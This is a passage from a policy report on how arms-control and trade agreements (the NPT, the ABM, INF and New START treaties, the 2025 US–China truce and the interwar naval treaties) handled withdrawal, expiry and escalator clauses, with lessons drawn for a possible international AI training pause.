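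The other members have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate and did not open a debate on the question. Official counts differ as a result. UNODA (2010) counted 189 members in a press kit, while the 2011 fact sheet listed 188 and noted that this excluded North Korea. DW reports that some UN documents still describe the country's status as uncertain.

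The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 and took no action. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions only after this test, and demanded that North Korea retract the withdrawal it had announced more than three years earlier. The legal uncertainty probably contributed little to the delay. The permanent members could have acted in 2003 whether or not North Korea was still a party, but China did not want to.

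A treaty could avoid the dispute over dates with one sentence saying that a party which stops its withdrawal notice must serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

### Building up as a member, then leaving

Even a full three months' notice from North Korea in 2003 would not have solved the larger problem, which is that a member can build most of what a weapons programme needs while in the NPT and then leave. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so a member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as it declares the work, accepts inspection and does not make a weapon. The standard inspection agreement lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT, so three months after giving notice the state is free of both the ban and the inspectors.

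When a state withdraws from the NPT, the other members get at most the three-month notice period plus the state's breakout time as warning, so the warning shrinks as the state builds up its nuclear program. Under the limits of the 2015 deal, Iran's breakout time was nearly a year, so a withdrawal would have given about fifteen months' warning. With its later stockpile of 60% enriched uranium and the same 5,060 old centrifuges it used under the deal, the warning would have been little more than three months. Enriching to 60% broke the 2015 deal, but the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so almost all of the lost warning time came from activity that a member may lawfully carry on under inspection.

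North Korea is a less clear example of a state acquiring nuclear technology through the treaty and then withdrawing than people sometimes suggest. It had started building its main plutonium reactor before it joined, hid some of its work, and received little foreign help under the treaty. Membership instead gave it time, since inspections began only in 1992, and later a bargaining position.

Some see nothing wrong with leaving in order to arm. Lecture notes by Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) interpret Article X as a provision for states that feel threatened "to leave the treaty and acquire nuclear weapons of their own". History partly supports this view, since states such as West Germany and Italy were renouncing a weapon that their adversary had, and they might not have joined without a way out. But this defence works best for a state that faces a new danger after joining in good faith, and Article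 X applies equally to one that planned its departure from the start. The clause has no test to distinguish them, and it is hard to think of one that a determined government couldn't pass.

An AI pause that capped training runs but let members keep buying chips would have a similar gap. A member could build a large computing cluster for permitted work, give notice of withdrawal, and start a run above the cap on the day the notice period ended.

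### Proposals to make leaving harder

North Korea's exit led to a series of proposals, most of which combined a few ideas. One was a European Union paper for the 2005 review conference, a meeting that treaty members hold roughly every five years.

The mildest proposal was to confirm that a state that withdraws remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. This largely restates general treaty law, though it would stop a state from using withdrawal to escape an investigation. It would not address capability that the state built lawfully.

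Requiring a state that withdraws to return the nuclear material and equipment that others sold it for peaceful use, or at least to keep them under permanent inspection, would limit some of that capability. American supply agreements already include a right to demand such a return in some circumstances. But a state could keep whatever it built for itself, such as North Korea's plutonium reactor or Iran's centrifuges, and a supplier cannot easily remove a radioactive reactor from a country that refuses to hand it over.

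Other proposals concerned the Security Council, which receives every withdrawal notice but has no duty to act on it. Several governments wanted the Council to meet automatically after a notice. Pierre Goldschmidt, formerly the IAEA's head of inspections, wanted it to go further and adopt a binding resolution in advance, under which inspections would continue if a state gave notice after the IAEA had found it in breach. As with Iran's snapback, deciding in advance would prevent a permanent member from using its veto later to protect an ally. The Council's inaction in April 2003 suggests that an automatic meeting would achieve much less if no consequence followed automatically.

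In September 2009 the Security Council adopted some of these proposals in Resolution 1887. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", affirmed that states remain responsible for violations committed before they withdraw, and encouraged suppliers to insist on a right to take back nuclear exports if the recipient withdraws. These are useful statements of policy, but a state's right to withdraw under Article X has not changed since 1970.

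#### Why they did not become treaty rules

The treaty's amendment procedure is close to unusable. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's 35-member board. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify it. Even then, the amendment binds only the parties that have ratified it, so a government considering withdrawal could decline to ratify and keep the old, easier exit terms.

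Review conferences offered another way, since they could at least agree on how to interpret Article X, but they work by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. The conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, mostly because of disputes over other issues. The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, none of which dealt with withdrawal. Before the 2026 conference, Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *War in the Middle East*, expected the debate over the attacks on Iran to deepen the members' divisions. Flatoff reports that the United States and Iran clashed at the opening over Iran's selection as a vice-president.

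Many non-aligned states also objected on principle. They regarded withdrawal as a sovereign right guaranteed by the treaty, and saw no reason to accept new burdens while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals and India, Israel and Pakistan faced no comparable penalty for never joining. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, but it is a weaker argument for protecting a state that withdraws while inspectors are investigating it, and the more modest proposals covered only such states.

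The non-aligned states had little to gain by agreeing. They had already accepted the treaty, made it permanent in 1995 and used up most of their bargaining power, so the right to leave was one of the few things they still held. States that want an AI pause to be difficult to leave would do better to restrict withdrawal in the first draft, because they can expect the same resistance if they try to add the restrictions later.

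### Iran threatens to leave

Iranian members of parliament had submitted about 15 drafts proposing withdrawal by September 2025, when the Europeans were restoring UN sanctions through snapback, according to Eghtesad Online. They submitted more after war began in February 2026. On 28 March, Malek Shariati introduced a bill that combined withdrawal with repeal of the law implementing the 2015 deal and support for new nuclear agreements with partner countries. Flatoff notes that any such bill would also need the Guardian Council's approval. The interim memorandum that Iran and the United States signed in June does not mention the NPT (Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?* (2026)).

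On 20 September another member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, filed a proposal under its most urgent procedure. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, treaty membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, of the national security commission, answered that Iran would not leave, on instructions from more senior officials. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating the idea in parliament could be damaging (Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026)). That order would violate the treaty, because a member may not make a weapon before it leaves. But lawful withdrawal has a weakness that explains his position, because a state must announce its plans three months before it is free to act on them.

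In November the debate reached the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses Iran's supreme leader. It called a revision of the country's defence doctrine inevitable and urged officials to consider withdrawal (Tasnim News Agency's *Revising Iran’s Defense Doctrine Inevitable* (2026)). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security commission, said that members had prepared and registered withdrawal bills and could pass them very quickly once the country's leadership had decided (Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026)).

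#### Why the threat may be worth more than the act

Several analysts who spoke to DW in August thought Iran gained more from threatening to leave than it would from leaving. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, thought other governments would almost certainly see withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb. The three months' notice would then give Israel and the United States a deadline, and they could attack before it passed. Leaving could also complicate Russia's work at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

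Iran would gain little by withdrawing, because it has already escaped much of the inspection that membership requires by suspending IAEA access in July 2025 while remaining a member. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, argued that staying in while limiting inspections keeps others unsure about Iran's capabilities and intentions, whereas withdrawing would turn "a dispute over compliance into an explicit declaration of intent".

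Sina Azodi, an Iran scholar, said in May that Iran's withdrawal would not necessarily mean it had decided to build a weapon, though it could lead other states in the region to reconsider their own membership (ExchangeMonitor's *Iran NPT exit could spur regional proliferation, scholar warns* (2026)). Iran's immediate safety, however, would depend more on how Israel and the United States interpreted the withdrawal than on Iran's actual intentions.

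Events so far fit the analysts' view. Iranian politicians have threatened to leave during repeated crises, but by late November 2026 parliament had still not passed a withdrawal bill. However, a threat loses value with repetition, and this one didn't prevent the attacks of 2025 or 2026. The calculation could change if Iran's leaders concluded that another attack was coming whatever they did, since they would then have much less to lose by starting the countdown.

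Iran's position also shows the limits of a stricter withdrawal clause. Tightening Article X would make formal withdrawal less attractive, but Iran already prefers to stay in the treaty and obstruct inspectors. A pause agreement that deterred withdrawal but had weak penalties for blocking inspections would probably encourage a reluctant party to do the same.

### Two treaties the United States left

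The United States has withdrawn from two arms treaties under clauses worded almost the same as Article X, but requiring six months' notice instead of three. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither superpower would risk attacking first if it could not block the retaliation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles.

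| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | One defended site with 100 interceptors for each side (after 1974) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| American notice | 13 December 2001 | 2 February 2019 |
| End of notice | 13 June 2002 | 2 August 2019 |
| Stated reason | Missile threats from states and groups outside the treaty | A Russian missile that broke the limit |
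| First newly permitted step | Work began on an interceptor site in Alaska two days later | Test of a previously banned type of missile sixteen days later |

In 2001 President George W. Bush justified withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by arguing that other states, and possibly terrorists, were acquiring long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Critics replied that the danger was still prospective, since neither North Korea nor Iran had a proven missile that could reach the American mainland, while the treaty's withdrawal clause refers to events that "have jeopardized" supreme interests. The objection had no legal effect because the clause left the decision to the United States.

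An outsider clause might have suited this situation better. The Clinton administration had tried to negotiate an amendment allowing a limited defence against small attacks, but Russia had refused. With no agreed way to loosen the limits in response to third countries, the United States had to choose between keeping the whole treaty and leaving it. The immediate reaction was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, however, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons that both countries had ratified but that had never entered into force. In 2018, sixteen years after the treaty ended, Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, so some of the consequences may have been delayed.

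In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and later of deploying it. Russia denied this and accused the United States of its own violations. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so neither government could use them to settle the dispute. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019 it suspended its own obligations on the ground of material breach and, at the same time, gave notice of withdrawal. The suspension took effect immediately, whereas withdrawal alone would have left the United States bound for another six months.

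Russia's conduct may not have been the only motive. When President Trump and his advisers explained the decision, they also mentioned that China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States could cite Russia's breach in its notice and also gain freedom to respond to China. Because a self-judging clause requires only a statement of reasons, nobody had to establish which reason was decisive.

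The treaty ended five years after the public accusation. Ending it did not penalise Russia, because it released both sides from the ban and let Russia lawfully deploy the missile that the United States had spent those years trying to make it destroy.

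## New START and the US–China trade truce: agreements with an end date

When the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, New START became the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and it was due to expire eighteen months later. It had been in force since 5 February 2011 and covered long-range weapons. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases to check. The limits didn't cover warheads in storage, which the Russian news agency TASS describes as "breakout potential" because either side could deploy them fairly quickly.

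Article XIV of New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set a term of ten years, which the parties could extend by up to five. Either party could withdraw on three months' notice under a clause with the same "supreme interests" wording as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because New START had only two parties, the withdrawal of either would end it.

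### The extension of 2021

The Obama administration briefly considered an early extension of New START in 2016 but never raised it with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). President Trump's first administration wanted an agreement that would include China and cover more types of Russian warhead, and it would not extend New START without concessions. Russia had asked for a five-year extension with no conditions. In October 2020, with the deadline approaching, Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads in return for a one-year extension, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify the freeze.

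President Biden took office sixteen days before New START was due to expire and accepted the full five-year extension without conditions. The United States and Russia completed the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline. Biden did not need a new Senate vote because the treaty already provided for an extension, but it allowed only one. To keep binding limits after February 2026, the two countries would have needed an amendment or a new treaty, and either would have required the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

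### A suspension the treaty did not provide for

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. The treaty has a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia put it into law within a week, although general treaty law normally requires three months' notice.

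Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal because it kept inspectors out while the United States stayed under the cap. Withdrawal would have freed the United States from the limits after three months. The United States responded in kind, ending its twice-yearly data reports in March 2023 and most of its notifications in June, but it stayed in the treaty. In a statement reported by BusinessDay, Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired and that the United States had made a similar commitment. For the treaty's last three years, both countries were under a cap that neither could verify through on-site inspections. Iran has also kept inspectors out while remaining in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

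### What happened when New START ran out

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally replied. In January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires. We'll do a better agreement" (quoted in NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legal limit on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades.

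Informal statements of restraint followed. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. On 11 February Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). This amounts to a conditional pause with no inspections, no notice period and no agreed way to tell whether the other side has ended it.

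The six months passed without a successor. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further offers (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said in July that Washington was not yet talking about increasing its warheads outright, but had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads and refit some bombers for nuclear use (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). Gatilov is not a neutral source, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* also describes both countries as appearing poised to deploy more weapons.

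In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because a replacement would take so long to negotiate (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump still wants a treaty that includes China. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (The Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

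Washington and Moscow had already been through a similar gap when START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, expired in December 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect. The two governments promised to act in the spirit of START in the meantime, and the gap did little harm. But they signed New START four months after START expired, whereas they had not started negotiating a replacement for New START when it expired in 2026.

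### The trade truce: what each side suspended

In 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100%, and each restricted exports that the other needed. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Each government issued orders suspending its own measures, most of them for a year from 10 November. The two countries did not sign a treaty. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, counts 54 government acts that implement the truce and the earlier talks that led to it.

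| Government | Measure suspended | Original end of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Additional 24% tariff on Chinese goods (a 10% tariff stayed) | 10 November 2026 |
| United States | Rule extending export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms | 9 November 2026 |
| United States | Port fees on China-linked ships | One year from 10 November 2025 |
| China | Additional 24% tariff on American goods (a 10% tariff stayed) | 10 November 2026 |
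| China | Six notices controlling exports of rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials | 10 November 2026 |
| China | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 November 2026 |
| China | Port fees on US-linked ships | One year from 10 November 2025 |

The American tariff date comes from an executive order, the White House's *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates Consistent With the Economic and Trade Arrangement* (2025). The Chinese export control dates come from two short notices from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) and *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025). Without a joint text, even the dates could be confused. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for China's system of exempting American goods from tariffs. The executive order,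 signed three days later, gives 10 November.

Some promises had a different end date from the truce, or none. China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028, two years beyond the truce. The United States cut another tariff by ten percentage points with no end date. The executive order allowed Trump to change its terms if China failed to keep its commitments, so the United States could respond to a breach without giving notice or waiting for November 2026.

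Unlike New START's expiry, the end of these suspensions would have restored restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the US export control agency, said its suspension would end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* that the licensing requirements would then "snap back". The truce therefore had a snapback that would take effect on a set date, whether or not either side had cheated.

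### Before and after 10 November 2026

The approaching end date gave companies a reason to prepare for the restrictions to return. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) advised clients to use the year to find out who owned their trading partners and to reduce their exposure. It doesn't show how many firms followed this advice.

On 23 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, although he said that China was keeping its soybean promise but falling short on other farm goods (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). Xi's arrival in Washington for a state visit probably influenced the timing as much as the deadline did, since neither leader would have wanted a trade war to overshadow the visit.

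Both governments also had a lot to lose if the truce lapsed. China's controls on critical minerals threatened American production of everything from smartphones to fighter jets, according to AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026). The American threat was weaker than a year earlier because courts had ruled the emergency tariffs invalid. Washington planned to replace them under another law, and it could still bring back the port fees and the export control rule.

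On 6 November, four days before the deadline, the United States formally extended its suspensions of port fees and of the export control rule, along with 178 exemptions from older tariffs (Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). China announced its own extensions on 9 November. On 24 November, it separately extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027 (Wang (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*).

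The truce survived its first end date, but with a much shorter term. Trump and Xi's governments had proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods but had not yet finalised them, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). Their talks in Shenzhen later that month changed no tariffs. The truce also did not stop new restrictions on matters it did not list. On 15 November the United States issued a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around its limits on access to advanced AI chips (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

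### Why one lapsed and the other continued

An end date clearly made the trade truce easier to accept. Neither government had to repeal its tariffs or controls, and each could tell critics at home that it had given up nothing permanently. The case that an end date helped is weaker for New START, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to limits without one in the ABM and INF treaties.

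In both agreements, the end date forced governments to make a decision they might otherwise have put off. It also gave companies and officials an occasion to lobby for or against renewal, a risk Finke raises for fixed-term AI agreements. Such pressure can also favour renewal. The week before the truce's deadline, the International Chamber of Shipping welcomed an American proposal to keep the port fees suspended.

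The more important difference is how soon expiry would do harm. If the truce lapsed, both countries would face tariffs and shortages within days. When New START lapsed, the United States and Russia became free to deploy more weapons, but the harm from an arms race would take years to appear. Trump evidently thought the United States could do without the treaty while it sought a better one. That gave him a stronger position than Putin, who wanted the limits to continue, but by December 2026 he had not secured a better agreement.

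An AI pause would resemble New START in this respect, because its expiry would free the parties to train larger models. The leading developer might even welcome that. Negotiators could add some of the truce's pressure to renew by attaching penalties to expiry, for example by suspending tariffs or export controls only while the pause lasts. Both sides would need to face a penalty they wanted to avoid. If the United States only lifted its chip controls for the length of the pause, the threat of their return would give China, but not the United States, a reason to renew.

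### Lapse unless renewed, or continue unless ended

Negotiators who want a regular review still have to choose what happens if the parties do nothing. The choice matters most when they disagree.

| Who wants the agreement to go on | Lapses unless renewed | Continues unless ended |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties | Continues, if they finish the renewal in time | Continues |
| One party | Ends on the set date | Continues until the other party gives notice and leaves |
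| Neither party | Ends on the set date | Ends when they agree to end it or one leaves |

If an agreement lapses by default, a reluctant party can end it by not answering a letter, which is roughly what the United States did with New START. It doesn't have to give reasons or accuse anyone. If New START had continued by default, the United States would have had to publicly decide to withdraw, as it did with the ABM and INF treaties, though that might not have saved the treaty.

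The default also affects what a party can demand for staying. Suppose developers A and B still each value a joint pause at 3 a month, but A is now so far ahead that a race would be worth 2.8 a month to A and only 1 to B. Both still prefer the pause. But if it lapses without a deal, B loses 2 a month and A loses only 0.2, so A can demand concessions for renewing. If they split the combined gain from renewal, 2.2 a month, equally, A gets 3.9 and B gets 2.1, which means B gives A concessions worth 0.9 a month.

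If the pause continues by default, A can't make that demand credibly, because it would lose 0.2 a month by leaving, so both keep 3 a month. Lapsing by default therefore favours the party that a race would hurt less, and continuing by default favours the party that needs the pause more. Russia's offer of a warhead freeze in October 2020 fits the example, since Russia wanted an extension more than the Trump administration did and was willing to make a concession to get one. If A would prefer to race, say because racing is worth 3.5 a month to it, it would leave under either default unless B gave it something worth at least 0.5 a month. Continuing by default would then hold A only for the notice period.

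The party ahead in AI has an obvious reason to insist that the pause lapse by default, and it may refuse to sign otherwise. A party that is behind might want the same thing if it fears being locked into second place. One compromise is a pause that renews each year unless a party objects six months before the renewal date. Any party could then leave at a renewal without claiming an emergency, and the others would have six months' warning. If no one objected, for instance because a government had changed two weeks before the deadline, the limits would stay in place.

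## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936: limits that loosen if others stay out

In the 1930s Japan, then the world's third naval power, stopped accepting limits on its fleet, much as China is now reluctant to join a successor to New START. The United States, Britain and France agreed to limits without Japan, but added clauses that would loosen them if a country outside the treaty built bigger ships.

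### Washington, 1922: one party's notice ends the treaty for all

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first of these treaties in Washington in February 1922. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

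| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a bore of 16 inches.

The treaty was to last until at least 31 December 1936. Unlike New START, it would then continue by default, ending for all five parties two years after any one of them gave notice. A party that wanted it to end at the earliest date had to give notice by the end of 1934, but missing that deadline would have mattered little, because giving notice a month late would have delayed the end by only a month.

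Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. It objected to "the ratio system", which limited it to 60% of the American or British tonnage in capital ships. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* records that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull, the American secretary of state, regretted the decision but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He added that the limits would stay in force for two more years, which left time to negotiate.

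Because the treaty ended for everyone, the other four were not left bound while Japan built freely. But the limits among those four also ended, though none of them had asked to leave, so they had to negotiate a new treaty to keep any limits.

The treaty did not forbid design work, and Japan used the notice period to design a much larger battleship. Shipbuilders began the first one in November 1937, and it entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. The other powers therefore had plenty of time to respond, though they did not know how large the ship would be.

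### London, 1930: matching increases

The Washington treaty set no limit on total tonnage for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to such limits in Part III of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy signed the treaty, but Part III did not bind them. Both had navies close to Britain and its Mediterranean sea routes, so Britain could not safely commit to a fixed total regardless of what they built.

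Article 21 dealt with this problem in three steps:

1. A party to Part III concludes that new construction by a country outside Part III has materially affected its security.
2. It tells the other parties how much more tonnage it needs in each category, and why. It may then make the increase without waiting for their agreement.
3. The others may make a proportionate increase in the same categories, and all three consult.

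The third step discouraged abuse because if Britain raised its destroyer total by a quarter, the United States and Japan could do the same. Britain would then gain on France and Italy but not on its treaty partners.

#### How the parties used Article 21

In July 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of its allowance of 150,000 tons. These were 37 ships, all more than 12 years old, according to Hansard (1936), the record of British parliamentary debates. The United States replied that it must do the same, "very reluctantly", as the New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936) reported.

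Britain's increase was about 27%, and a proportionate increase in Japan's destroyer allowance of 105,500 tons would have been about 28,000 tons. Japan instead proposed to keep 11,059 tons of extra destroyers and 15,598 tons of extra submarines, according to the press report *OLD NAVAL VESSELS*. The total was slightly below 28,000 tons, but Article 21 allowed matching increases only in the category that the first party had named. The extra submarines were also 30% of Japan's submarine allowance. Another press report, *JAPANESE NAVY*, noted that the British Empire had no surplus submarines to match them.

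The United States objected and suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 for the submarines, and Japan agreed. In an informal statement attached to a memorandum by Turner and Dooman, the State Department accepted that Japan would be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the extra submarines. Japan gave formal notice on 28 December 1936, three days before the treaty expired.

By then the parties largely ignored Article 21's main condition, which was new construction by an outsider. Japan cited "the present international situation". Sir Samuel Hoare, Britain's navy minister, gave a similar reason that month for keeping five old cruisers (Hansard, 17 December 1936). Nobody challenged either explanation. This did little harm, because the ships were old and the treaty was about to end. In a treaty with years left to run, parties that each interpret such a clause for themselves could use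 it to raise the cap for almost any reason, restrained only by the others' right to match.

### London, 1936: a gun limit with a deadline

Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936, and Italy, under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, refused to sign the resulting treaty. The United States, Britain and France signed this *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* on 25 March 1936. It dropped the caps on total tonnage and limited only the size and guns of individual ships. Each party also had to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship at least four months before starting work on it.

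The treaty was to run until the end of 1942. It had no ordinary withdrawal clause, but the parties could loosen or suspend particular limits in several ways.

| Article | Event | What a party could do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A Washington power had not accepted the 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Mount guns of up to 16 inches | None |
| 6 | Any country's cruiser building affected the party's security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, as could the others | The usual four months' advance information |
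| 24 | The party was at war | Suspend any or all obligations | None after notice |
| 25 | An outsider authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine above the limits | Exceed the limits on ships and guns for the rest of the treaty | Three months |
| 26 | Another change of circumstances affected the party's security | Change its building programme for the current year | Three months |

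The 14-inch limit was two inches below the Washington limit. Japan and Italy had a reason to accept it, since a refusal would let the others mount larger guns. The condition was also easy to check, because it depended on whether Japan had agreed to the limit, not on what Japan was building.

Before the deadline, a U.S. State Department telegram listed Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union among the countries willing to accept a 14-inch limit on guns, although the Soviet Union wanted an exception for two ships. Japan refused on 27 March 1937 (Hansard, 1937), and the limit rose to 16 inches. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* shows that the United States then asked the other naval powers to keep to 14 inches voluntarily. By July the United States had announced that it would use 16-inch guns.

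Shipbuilders could not wait for the deadline. Britain had already designed its new battleships around 14-inch guns and kept those guns because a redesign would have taken about 18 months. The United States had designed two battleships with 14-inch guns that could be replaced with 16-inch ones, and it made the change even though the ships' armour was meant to withstand only 14-inch shells.

If a training compute limit might rise on a known date, developers would have the same reason to build for the higher limit in advance, and doing so would also shorten their breakout times.

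### 1938: raising the battleship limit

Invoking Article 25, the main "escalator clause", required better information. By early 1938 there were repeated reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. American officials believed it was building or planning one or two 43,000-ton ships, according to the press report *STRONG CRUISERS*, while Time put the figure at 46,000. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances, and Japan refused on 12 February.

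The refusal created a legal problem for the parties because Article 25 applied only if an outsider had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, acknowledged that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had done so. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, preferred Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances. But the American official Pierrepont Moffat pointed out in a note that Article 26 affected only the current year's building programme, while Article 25 would lift the limits on size and guns.

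The parties used Article 25. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed to argue that Japan's refusal to answer left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports. This stretched the text, which required an actual ship rather than a suspected one. The argument was still reasonable, because Japan could otherwise have kept its rivals under the old limit by refusing to answer.

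Britain and the United States gave notice around the end of March. The press report *NAVY STRENGTH* said that France did not intend to exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did, and that naval circles in Tokyo argued that larger American ships would force Japan to build larger ones too. Japan had already started its first oversized battleship the previous November.

#### Why the parties agreed on a new ceiling

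During the three-month wait, the parties had to try to minimize departures from the treaty. The United States at first wanted no upper limit. At a meeting on 12 April, described in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, France objected that having no limit would encourage other European navies to build and that the competition might spread to smaller ships. Lord Chatfield, the British admiral who chaired most of the meeting, and his colleagues thought even a high limit was better than none. Britain also had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, and would have to tell them what it planned to build.

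In May the United States gave way. In another telegram from Hull to Kennedy, it accepted a limit of 45,000 tons, the lowest figure Washington would agree to, and kept the 16-inch gun limit. The three governments signed a protocol on these terms on 30 June 1938, raising the battleship limit by 10,000 tons, or 29%. Duff Cooper, by then Britain's navy minister, told Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted and that Britain did not intend for the time being to build above 40,000 tons (Hansard, 1938).

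The negotiations restricted the loosening more than the wording of Article 25 did. Once the three months had passed, each party would have been free to exceed the limits on carriers, submarines and guns as well as battleships, unless the parties agreed otherwise, but the protocol changed only the size of battleships. The 1930 clause gave firmer protection on this point, because it limited matching increases to the category the first party had named and to the same proportion.

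### What the escalator clauses achieved

None of the three main parties left the treaty before the Second World War. The United States could respond to Japan without giving up the exchange of building plans or the limits on other ships. The ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, offered no comparable option. But this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the escalator clauses, because the United States, Britain and France were not preparing to fight one another and would probably have cooperated even under a less flexible treaty.

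Italy joined the revised arrangement on 2 December 1938, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The higher limit may have made this easier, though Italy had already promised to join the 1936 treaty in a wider agreement with Britain that April.

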